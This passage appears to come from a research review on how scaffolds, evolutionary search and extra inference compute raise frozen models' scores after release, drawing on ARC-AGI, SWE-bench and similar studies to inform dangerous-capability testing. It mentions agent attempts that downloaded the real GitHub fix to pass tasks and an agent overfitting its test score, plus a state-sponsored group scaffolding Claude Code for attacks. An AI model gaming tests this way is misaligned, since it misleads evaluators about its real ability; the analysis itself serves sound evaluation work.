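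TurboEvolve also cost 71% less than OpenEvolve on average when both systems evaluated the same number of programs. On the circle puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cost of 800 programs fell from $22.51 to $1.12, and the average result improved slightly. Most of the saving comes from sending the long prompt once instead of once per program.

To check whether joint requests had another benefit, Yang and colleagues replaced each one with separate requests that had exactly the same context. On the one task and model they tried, joint requests still scored 4.85% better after nearly the same number of programs, possibly because a model repeats itself less when it writes its alternatives side by side. Varying the number of programs per request mostly saved time. The adaptive version reached a total of 2.635 on the circles after about 212 programs, compared with 369 for the fastest fixed setting,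 but both ended at the same score.

All the systems in this comparison were evolutionary, so it shows that one evolutionary search can beat another, but not that evolution beats plain sampling. The price difference still matters for a threshold tied to a budget. If an evaluator uses OpenEvolve and an attacker uses a system twenty times cheaper, the same amount of money buys them very different searches.

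A more elaborate procedure can also make results worse. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to follow the scientific method while writing a program to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Before each attempt, the agent wrote a hypothesis and predicted the attempt's score, and afterwards it explained any difference between the predicted and actual scores. The agent's program beat a standard tool, and Smith then tested whether the procedure was the reason.

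In a preregistered experiment, Smith compared ten versions of the loop, running each ten times with GLM-4.7. The full procedure scored 0.794 on average after 15 attempts. Taking the best of 15 independent attempts would give an expected score of 0.846 and use about 15 million tokens, compared with 111 million for the full procedure. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts. The best version scored 0.890 and gave the agent little more than the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its last attempt.

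That advantage disappeared on DNA data the search had not used. The minimal loop's best program scored 0.874 there, the best fresh attempt 0.876 and the full procedure's best program 0.877. In one run, the score on the new data fell from 0.844 to 0.699 as the agent kept improving its score on the original test. Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what training put into the weights and do not reason beyond it. The experiment tested one model on one problem, which is weak support for such a general claim. It better supports the narrower claim that a plausible procedure can use most of a search budget and achieve less than fresh attempts would.

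### What people contribute

Changing the prompt or starting solution can change the result even when the model and search program stay the same. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on the circle puzzle with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints and the best known total. All three runs reached the top score. When they removed the hints, one of three runs did. Three runs per version is very few, and Beck and colleagues matched their best circle score without an initial prompt or starting code. On the Erdős problem, however, removing the starting solution made their results much worse.

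The way people state the problem can matter even more. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value for the uncertainty inequality, a problem from Fourier analysis where lower is better, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482 for $20 each. With all three methods, the new formulation gained about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's original search had.

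A capability test therefore measures the testers' knowledge of the subject as well as the model. If they formulate the task badly, a larger search budget may only bring them closer to a low maximum score. An expert attacker could start with a better formulation. To measure this effect, evaluators could give specialists and non-specialists the same model, search program and budget. Adding that comparison doubles the two-by-two table to eight cells, which requires 320 runs at 40 per cell.

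### Weak and strong models in the same search

The evidence on model strength is more mixed than in the invented example. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but AlphaEvolve did better with stronger ones. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model was better value on an easy problem. They also report that a search using only expensive models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally used a cheap model, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions added variety.

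Oved and colleagues repeated part of their token comparison with other models. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again had a large advantage on the Heilbronn problem (17% to 26%) and a small one on the circles. Across nine combinations of method and task, evolution's average advantage over sampling was about 2% with GPT-5-mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advantage measured on one model can therefore greatly understate the advantage on another, even when the tasks and search programs stay the same. The result doesn't establish that stronger models gain more, because GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both among their companies' cheaper models and neither is clearly stronger.

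In TurboEvolve's results, the newer of two models from the same family gained more from a change of search method on one task and less on another. On one of the graphics-chip tasks, replacing OpenEvolve with TurboEvolve raised the best score from 2.21 to 2.26 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but from 1.91 to 2.89 with Gemini 3 Flash. On the circles, it raised the best total by 0.005 with the older model and by only 0.0001 with the newer one, which was already close to the best known total. These figures are the best of five runs, so chance may account for part of the differences, but gains will always shrink as scores approach a limit, as on the circles.

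An evaluator should therefore measure the gain from search on the model being released. A margin carried over from an older model will be too small if the new one makes better use of feedback, and too large if the new one already solves most of the tasks without search. When a full search on every task takes too much compute, the evaluator can run the new model with and without search on a sample of tasks, concentrating on those it sometimes fails. Search can't improve results on tasks the model always solves, so a test made up mostly of them would make search look useless.

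## Scaffolding and extra computing time on ordinary benchmarks

The searches described so far used an evaluator to score every candidate, but most scaffolds don't have one. Researchers have measured how much a frozen model gains from scaffolds without an evaluator, and from more inference compute, on harmless benchmarks such as fixing bugs or answering questions from the web. The reported gains range from zero to more than 40 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from the quality of the comparison scaffold.

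### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$, and an enhancement raises its score to $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the compute needed to train a model that scores $p^*$ without the enhancement. Then

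$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

They ran no experiments of their own and mostly searched published results for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. Such a case gives a lower bound on the enhancement's gain, measured as the equivalent increase in training compute. For example, LATS, an agent program that explores a tree of possible actions, let GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 on a set of short programming exercises. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

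They sorted enhancements into five classes:

- tools, such as a web browser;
- prompting, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning;
- scaffolding, such as agent programs;
- solution choice, which means generating several answers and picking one;
- data, which means better material for fine-tuning.

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. They typically required less than 1% of the original training compute, but that figure covers only the one-off fine-tuning that some enhancements need, not labour or inference. LATS needs no fine-tuning, but it tries five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice per option, so it uses about 80 times as much inference compute as a single answer. Many of the tool and data enhancements also change the weights, so their gains are weak evidence about frozen models.

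The trade between training and inference is clearest in AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests. A version with 300 million weights and a million samples per problem beat a version with 9 billion weights and a thousand samples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger version took 100 times as much compute to train. But the compute needed for each sample grows roughly with the number of weights, so the small version used about 33 times as much inference compute on each problem. If a sample is 500 tokens long, the extra inference would cancel the saving in training after roughly 230,000 problems. The small version would therefore be the better choice for someone with one problem to solve, but not for a company with millions of users.

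The measure has several weaknesses, most of which its inventors point out. If more training barely improves scores on a benchmark, any enhancement that does improve them gets an enormous gain. One combination of fine-tuning and majority voting got a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, which is hard to take literally. Inefficiently trained comparison models also inflate the figure. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with a different set of models, it was much smaller. The ratio is also meaningless for tasks such as browsing the web, which no bare model can do at any size.

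Later work makes the unit look less stable. An essay on software progress from the research group Epoch AI discusses experiments in which a transformer matched an older design with 6.3 times less compute at one training scale and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. A gain measured on one model may therefore not hold for a bigger one. Developers also now do a lot of their training after pre-training and publish too little about it for outsiders to estimate $C$ well. The agent studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report percentage points or prices instead.

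### The same model in different scaffolds

The most popular test bed is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and the project's tests check the result. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold changes the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Changing only the prompts and settings had much less effect on a simpler benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One model's score varied between 74% and 80%, which is within the noise for a test that small.

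Other comparisons show larger differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost for models in more than one scaffold. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models from the same leaderboard and found that, in the best cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Inference prices at a fixed level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of progress.

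They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after controlling for price and benchmark. This probably overstates the effect of scaffolds relative to models, because stronger models usually cost more, so controlling for price removes part of their advantage. Most of the specialised scaffolds were also built for the benchmark they ran on. Even so, on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, the specialised scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others.

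Polished scaffolds differ much less from each other. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares the time horizons models reach in two commercial coding agents and in METR's simpler scaffolds. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. One METR scaffold, ReAct, lets the model act, look at the result and repeat. The other, Triframe, has several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals, which makes it a small search with the model as its own evaluator. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

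Codex has a much larger advantage when it is compared with a weaker scaffold. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, both in Codex and in a scaffold with only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex. The two results don't contradict each other, since the benchmarks differ, but the size of the gain from Codex depends on which scaffold it replaces.

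None of these comparisons measures how much a score varies between identical runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks, and one model's score varied by up to 27 points across scaffolds. None of the differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, and rerunning one combination of model and scaffold unchanged raised its score from 73% to 87%.

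In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the variation between reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. All seven attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted up to 445 others. On the hard tasks, the typical scaffold switch changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as the typical rerun, while switching models changed 26%. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, and the data rule out an average difference of more than 2 points.

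There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model on the larger set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. The deficit seems to come partly from OpenCode not prompting the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the increase could be due to chance.

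Faults like this probably account for many of the largest published scaffold effects. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who uses a badly connected scaffold can greatly underestimate a model, and an outsider may recover all of the lost performance by fixing a setting. Once the scaffold works properly, switching to another well-made coding agent adds little.

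Tools can also raise a score by exposing the answer. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the real fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. CAIS had to hide each project's later history for the same reason.

### When more tokens help

Spending more tokens or money inside a scaffold often produces no measurable gain. METR worried that Claude Code might have run out of tokens and raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid about three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one coding agent, in which token use nearly doubled but performance with a fixed model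 did not improve significantly.

Yet small models do sometimes match larger ones this way. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, which matched OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. It used recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines several of its own answers into better ones. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They still regard Gemini 3 as generally superior, so beating a model on selected benchmarks does not establish equal general capability.

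How a system uses tokens seems to matter more than how many it uses. A coding agent that resends its long instructions at every step uses many tokens without producing any new ideas. Sampling and combining answers uses tokens to generate alternatives, which give the model a chance to correct a mistake.

A stronger model can also do the difficult reasoning once, by writing a scaffold that a weaker model can reuse. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for the frozen GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were puzzles about what people in a story believe, want or know about each other. Each strong model had 195 solved examples for testing and could revise its scaffold repeatedly. A human evaluator then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions. The best scaffold raised average accuracy from 49% to 91%.

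The gain came mostly from moving work out of the small model and into ordinary code, which sorted questions by type, tracked facts and enforced the answer format. The model's own reasoning did not improve much. On one of the four benchmarks, the builders found that fixed rules could exploit how the questions were constructed. A scaffold like that may fail on the same puzzle written by someone else. But on a narrow task whose structure does not change, the user needs only the small, cheap model and a copy of the code.

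### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Goemans and colleagues argue that basic additions give diminishing returns as models improve, while complex systems can give increasing returns. The usual explanation for the diminishing returns is that developers train models to do what the scaffold used to do. For example, step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting trick, and many models now do it without being prompted.

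*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects SWE-bench Verified scores from two generations of Claude models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled test with preregistered hypotheses. Starace ran five models in ReAct and in two scaffolds that plan before acting, with three attempts at each of 139 questions.

| Source and test | Weaker or older model | Stronger or newer model |
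|---|---|---|
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion*: lowest to highest scaffold, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33.6% to 53.6% | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, 73.2% to 77.6% |
| CAIS: command line to Codex, SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano, 37.4% to 52.1% | GPT-5.4, 50.5% to 54.7% |
| Starace: gap between scaffolds, easier GAIA questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, 25 points | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 points |
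| Starace: gap between scaffolds, harder GAIA questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, 26 points | Claude Opus 4.7, 28 points |

Three of the four rows fit the part of the claim about diminishing gains. In CAIS's results, the smallest model in Codex beat the full GPT-5.4 at a bare command line. High scores leave less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller gains. Switching from the lowest-scoring scaffold to the highest-scoring one removed 30% of the older Claude's failures but only 16% of the newer models'. However, the survey compares more scaffolds for the older model, which tends to widen the range, and it combines two newer models.

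Liu and Han's checks on Claude Opus 5 support the same conclusion. Removing its file-editing tools, removing its command line, and going back to a year-old release of Claude Code each changed the result by at most one task out of 45. The survey reports that mini-SWE-agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code, reached 76.8% with Opus 4.5, compared with 77.6% for a much more elaborate system.

The last row of the table is the main evidence for the other half of the claim, but it is weaker than it appears. Opus scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the better planning scaffold after Starace excluded attempts disrupted by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The two planning scaffolds also shared a set of tools that differed from ReAct's, and they helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools could explain much of the difference.

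Starace also switched off every model's built-in reasoning to save money, which may have removed the skill that Opus had absorbed. Liu and Han found weak evidence of this with a small Qwen model. Without reasoning, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, or only five of the 45 tasks, and did not fall in the two richer scaffolds.

Other results point against increasing returns. Qian and colleagues' elaborate scaffolds helped GPT-5.4-mini more than the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. In Starace's own data, the multi-agent scaffold clearly outperformed ReAct on the harder questions for all three Claude models, weak and strong, but not for Google's or OpenAI's best models. How a developer trains a model seems to affect its gains from scaffolding at least as much as the model's strength does.

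In theory, models should absorb some scaffolds more easily than others. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which student models learned to work without the scaffold their teacher used. Students the same size as the teacher performed worse than it did, but larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under a standard but unproved assumption about computational complexity, that a model writing only a short chain of thought cannot reproduce some search scaffolds. A search program can therefore keep some advantage over a model that has already absorbed planning and tool use, though the proof doesn't establish that this advantage grows as models improve.

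On present evidence, simple scaffolds add less to newer models, at least for coding. It is still unclear whether complex scaffolds add more. The decline in scaffold gains on coding benchmarks is little reason to assume that gains from search will shrink too, because almost none of these studies ran a search with an outside evaluator.

### What an average hides

Two scaffolds with the same average score can solve different tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on one about using websites, though the lower estimate is very uncertain. The paper also estimates an 84% probability that which tasks get solved depends more on the scaffold than on the model.

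Liu and Han found no such pattern among their coding agents. With the two Qwen models, they looked at tasks that only one of a pair of scaffolds solved in each of two rounds. The same scaffold succeeded both times on five tasks, and a different one succeeded each time on seven, about what chance would produce. The scaffolds in the other analysis differed more from one another, so both results may be right.

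A threshold for dangerous abilities may depend on whether anyone can complete one particular task, in which case even random differences between scaffolds matter. Suppose two scaffolds each solve 22 of 45 tasks, including three that the other doesn't solve. Their scores are equal, but someone who tries both and can recognise a success solves 25. Two runs of a single scaffold would do as well if their results differed as often. To find out whether using different scaffolds helps more than repeating one, a tester can compare one run in each of three scaffolds with three runs in the best one.

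## How released models gained ability over time

A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argued that a model's most capable version does not yet exist at release, partly because people keep building scaffolds for it. Testing that claim requires a score from around the release, a later score on the same tasks, and some assurance that the model was the same both times. Few published cases have all three, and most of the best ones come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles on which outsiders compete using search programs built around commercial models.

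### Search programs on the ARC-AGI puzzles

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. A program can evaluate a candidate rule by applying it to the example pairs and counting the correct cells. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, publishes some puzzles and keeps a semi-private set for checking scores.

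ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, from mid-2024, lists a score of 5% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research scored 43% with the same model by having it write and refine many Python programs for each puzzle. That December, Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% without a search, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Berman's search generated up to 500 Python functions per puzzle and included the best ones in prompts asking for better ones.

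*How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (Berman, 2025) describes a similar search with xAI's Grok 4. It evolved instructions in plain English because the newer puzzles were awkward to express as code. Other calls to Grok 4 followed each instruction on the example pairs so that the program could score it. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives Grok 4's scores without the search.

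Two companies then built similar searches around newer models. Poetiq used Gemini 3 Pro, and ARC Prize (2025) verified the result. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes running an evolutionary search of at most 16 rounds per puzzle on three models with identical prompts.

| Model and release | Search | Time since release | Puzzles | First score (cost each) | Later score (cost each) |
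|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Greenblatt | 1–2 months | Version 1, semi-private | 5% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024, updated October | Berman | About 6 months, or 2 after the update | Version 1, semi-private | 14% | 53.6% (limit of $20) |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Berman | 2 months | Version 1 | 68% ($1) | 79.6% ($8.42) |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Berman | 2 months | Version 2 | 16% ($2–4) | 29.4% |
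| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Poetiq | 2 days | Version 2, semi-private | 31% ($0.81) | 54% ($31) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | Imbue | 2 months | Version 2, public | 34.0% | 61.4% ($2.42) |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Imbue | 1 month | Version 2, public | 12.1% | 34.0% ($2.67) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Imbue | About a week | Version 2, public | 88.1% | 95.1% ($8.71) |

These gains came quickly. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Poetiq announced its preliminary result on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released the model. Six-monthly retests like those Anthropic once promised would have come too late for every result in the table.

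But the methods were mostly not new. Berman's 2025 search reused the architecture from 2024, and Imbue started from Poetiq's published prompts and then changed the search. A tester with a copy of an earlier program could probably have found much of the gain on release day. These rows are better evidence that testers leave known methods untried than that outsiders need months to invent better ones.

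Imbue's three runs also bear on whether stronger models gain less from search. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the three models, gained only 7 percentage points, compared with 22 for Kimi K2.5 and 27 for Gemini 3 Flash, because it had few failures left to fix. The search removed 59% of its failures, compared with 42% of Flash's and 25% of Kimi's, though the search also cost more than three times as much per puzzle with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

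The evaluator in these searches is imperfect, since many programs fit the example pairs and still fail on the new grid. For example, one puzzle has a red dividing line in all its examples but a yellow or green one in the test. Imbue therefore based 90% of a program's score on the examples, 7% on a model's judgement of whether the program would suit the new grid, and 3% on how simple the code was.

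In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman reports a small test of what evolution added. With 200 calls per puzzle, a single batch of independent programs solved 42 of 60 training puzzles, and four successive generations solved 45. The three-puzzle difference could easily be chance. Most of the jump probably came from having many attempts and a way to check them.

### One model, three scores

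The third version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. It scores agents on how many levels they complete and how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize tests models in a deliberately plain harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains part of that low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, the unchanged model scored 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens.

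In the same month, *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reported 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games. In NVIDIA's harness, the agent writes a small program that simulates the game. After each move, it compares the program's prediction with what happened and fixes the program if they differ. Once the predictions are reliable, it searches for a plan inside the simulation, where mistakes don't use up game actions.

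The score rose by 72 points, and 25 of those came from settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and Codex. Calling those 25 points a post-release gain would be misleading, because users of those products had the benefit all along and the first test did not measure it. The other 47 points are more plausibly a post-release gain, although differences in spending could account for some of them.

A model's measured gain after release can depend heavily on which harness sets its starting score. In ARC Prize's later test on semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in the standard harness and 99.9% for about $19,000 in one that uses OpenAI's own features for carrying reasoning forward (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). If an outsider reached 100% with the model next year, the gain since release would be about 37 points measured from the first score and 0.1 points measured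 from the second.

Other teams have reported similar jumps on the public games. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an unverified score of 36.08% for $1,005 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.25% for $8,900 without Symbolica's scaffold. The model was then about seven weeks old. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in ARC Prize's test and 100% in a system built by NVIDIA, which warns that the reasoning settings and test conditions differed. Strands Agents reached 99.95% with the same model in a different harness, so the high score does not depend on one team's code.

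### Smaller gains on software tasks

The gain was much smaller in the best-dated case, which comes from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software tasks described earlier. Anthropic reported a score of 49% with a simple prompt and two tools when it released the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and predicted that outside developers would quickly do better. By early 2025, a scaffold called PatchPilot had reached 53.6%, or 23 more tasks.

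*From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, about five times the gain from PatchPilot. But *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that elicitation mattered much more than the model version on some agentic tasks.

The gain may be small partly because SWE-bench hides its tests from the model. Anthropic observed that the model often "thinks" it has succeeded when it has failed. A search on these tasks has to write its own tests or guess which candidate is right, whereas an ARC-AGI puzzle comes with examples to check candidates against.

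Re-running old models is a more direct way to look for gains. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when its staff re-ran key models in February 2026 with a new scaffold, new environments and new token limits. They changed all three at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone. Some of it may come from repairing faults in the original test.

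### A group that built its own system

Unlike benchmark competitors, attackers usually don't publish their results. Goemans and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. They use it as an example of misuse that a developer may not anticipate before release.

The case shows that a capable adversary will put work into a scaffold around someone else's model. The scaffold's contribution can't be measured from this case because there is no score for the same attacks without it. A skilled group might also have succeeded at some of the work without a model.

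### Other reasons a later score can be higher

Suppose the first score came from model $m$ in scaffold $s$ on budget $b$, and the later one from $m'$, $s'$ and $b'$. With $P$ as before, the rise has three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(m',s',b') - P(m,s,b) ={}& \underbrace{P(m',s,b)-P(m,s,b)}_{\text{changed model}} \\
&+ \underbrace{P(m',s,b')-P(m',s,b)}_{\text{more spending}} \\
&+ \underbrace{P(m',s',b')-P(m',s,b')}_{\text{better method}}
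\end{aligned}
$$

Separating the effects of the model, the scaffold and the budget takes two extra runs, one of the old scaffold on the current model and one of the old scaffold with the larger budget. Published cases rarely include both runs.

A silent update would raise the score in the first extra run, with nothing else changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a likely example. Berman used the "latest version" of the model in December 2024, but the 14% baseline was already on ARC Prize's leaderboard in mid-2024, before the October update. Some of the 40-point rise may therefore come from Anthropic's update. The same problem affects this model's range of 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench, because the survey that reports it lists all the scores under one model name.

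If higher spending explains the rise, the old method will do about as well on the new budget. Spending is a likely explanation because Poetiq's search cost 38 times as much per puzzle as a plain answer from Gemini 3 Pro. But Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle, while Poetiq scored 54% at $30.57. This suggests that a better method also contributed, though Deep Think is not simply the old method with a larger budget.

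Small changes can also raise spending. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares two nearly identical prompts for a Codex-based agent. One gave higher average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 set-ups but also used more tokens, which may explain part of its advantage. Higher spending cannot explain Symbolica's result, which cost about a ninth as much, or OpenAI's, which used a sixth of the output tokens.

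Leaked answers affect a frozen model differently. Nothing published after training can change its weights, but its training data may already have included the answers, which would raise both scores. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's correct colour codes without being given them, a strong sign that its training data included ARC material. A scaffold's author can also tune the scaffold on public puzzles after the model's release, in which case the gain should be larger on those puzzles than on hidden ones.

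An old search program called icecuber shows such a gap, scoring 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones. The early model-based searches don't fit this pattern. In ARC Prize's 2024 results, Berman's search added 37.5 points on the public puzzles and 39.6 on the semi-private ones, while Greenblatt's added 33 and 38. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain those two gains. Nobody can make this check for results that exist only on public puzzles, including Imbue's. Imbue submitted its program for semi-private testing, but ARC Prize had paused new submissions.

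The hardest problem to correct for is that people publish successes. Published results therefore include few small gains and omit the many scaffolds that added nothing or made things worse. The successful scaffolds' scores also tend to drop on new tasks. ARC Prize added to this bias with its early leaderboard rules, under which it paid verification costs only for entries that beat the top score by at least 1%.

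*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports all 27 of its attempts to have a model build a harness for ARC-AGI-3. In each attempt, the model tried its harness on five games and revised it twice. The finished harnesses' scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and gains were larger on those five games than on unseen ones. Keeping whichever version did best on the five games gave an average gain of 4.5 points on unseen games, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 8.7. This gain comes from revising an existing harness, so it should be smaller than the gain from adding one. Even so, it is far below the 72 points in the GPT-5.6 Sol case.

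### Forecasting the gains

A developer that could predict how much outsiders would add to a model could account for that gain before releasing it. Soon after Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring enhancements by the training compute they replace, Eli and Joel tried to turn that measure into a forecast for the risk-assessment group SaferAI. They extended the data on individual enhancements into a trend over time and got what they call "very rough estimates" of the rate of improvement. They mainly concluded that the data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments.

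They acknowledge that the work contains a lot of guesswork, not all of it well justified. One of their main doubts is how well enhancements combine. Suppose five enhancements are each worth a fivefold increase in training compute. If their effects multiply, the total is $5^5 = 3{,}125$, but if all five correct the same mistakes, it may be little more than 5. An error in the growth rate also compounds. A gain that doubles every six months reaches 16-fold in two years, while one that doubles every year reaches fourfold.

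Eli and Joel also wanted results on benchmarks relevant to dangerous abilities, because a trend for average tasks may not hold there. The cases above support that doubt, since searches added about 40 points on some puzzles while a new scaffold added fewer than 5 on software tasks. They also suggest that a single model's scores don't rise smoothly. Scores jumped when somebody connected an existing search to the model, sometimes within days.

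Later predictions have mostly come true, but they were easy to make. Those 23 extra tasks justified Anthropic's confidence in outside developers. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) predicted significant progress on harnesses that year, and the public record rose from Symbolica's 36% to NVIDIA's 100%, partly because models improved. ARC Prize had predicted in 2025 that general improvements of this kind would move "behind the API", into the service that developers sell. OpenAI's features for retaining reasoning partly fit that prediction, though they manage a model's memory and do not run a search.

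None of these predictions included a size or a probability, and only the one about harnesses had a deadline, so almost any progress would have confirmed them. A more useful forecast would give, for example, a 60% chance that by next June somebody will use a named set of weights to solve half of a fixed set of tasks for under $10 per task. After checking a few dozen such forecasts, developers would know how much to trust the next one.

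### Open weights and company interfaces

An open-weight model's weights stay available while useful methods accumulate, so the best result anyone can get from them never falls. Goemans and colleagues point out that a scaffold's recipe also spreads freely once people know it. A scaffold designed in 2028 for a much better model may work on weights from 2026, and users can also fine-tune those weights. Eli and Joel argue that an assessment of open release should therefore include later enhancements. They apply the same reasoning to stolen weights, which are just as hard to recall.

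A model behind a company's interface gains ability over a shorter period, and less predictably, than a released model. The company can watch for a dangerous search, block the account or retire the model, and outsiders can't improve on a retired version. But the company can also build a successful outside method into its service, as OpenAI did with chain-of-thought reasoning in o1, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. People who could never have built the scaffold themselves then got the gain automatically.

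In Imbue's results, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scored 34.0% with search, the same score as Gemini 3 Flash without it. For $2.67 a puzzle, search gave users of an open-weight model the performance of a cheap commercial one, and no company could cut off their access.

Later gains on old open weights matter less once a better open-weight model is available, because a misuser would normally switch to it. The old model stays relevant if it is cheaper to run, is already fine-tuned for the task, or lacks safeguards that the new one has. The developer of a commercial model can reassess how much later gains matter whenever circumstances change and still act on the answer, but the developer of an open-weight model has to judge this before release, including for scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

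## Tests in cybersecurity, biology and AI research

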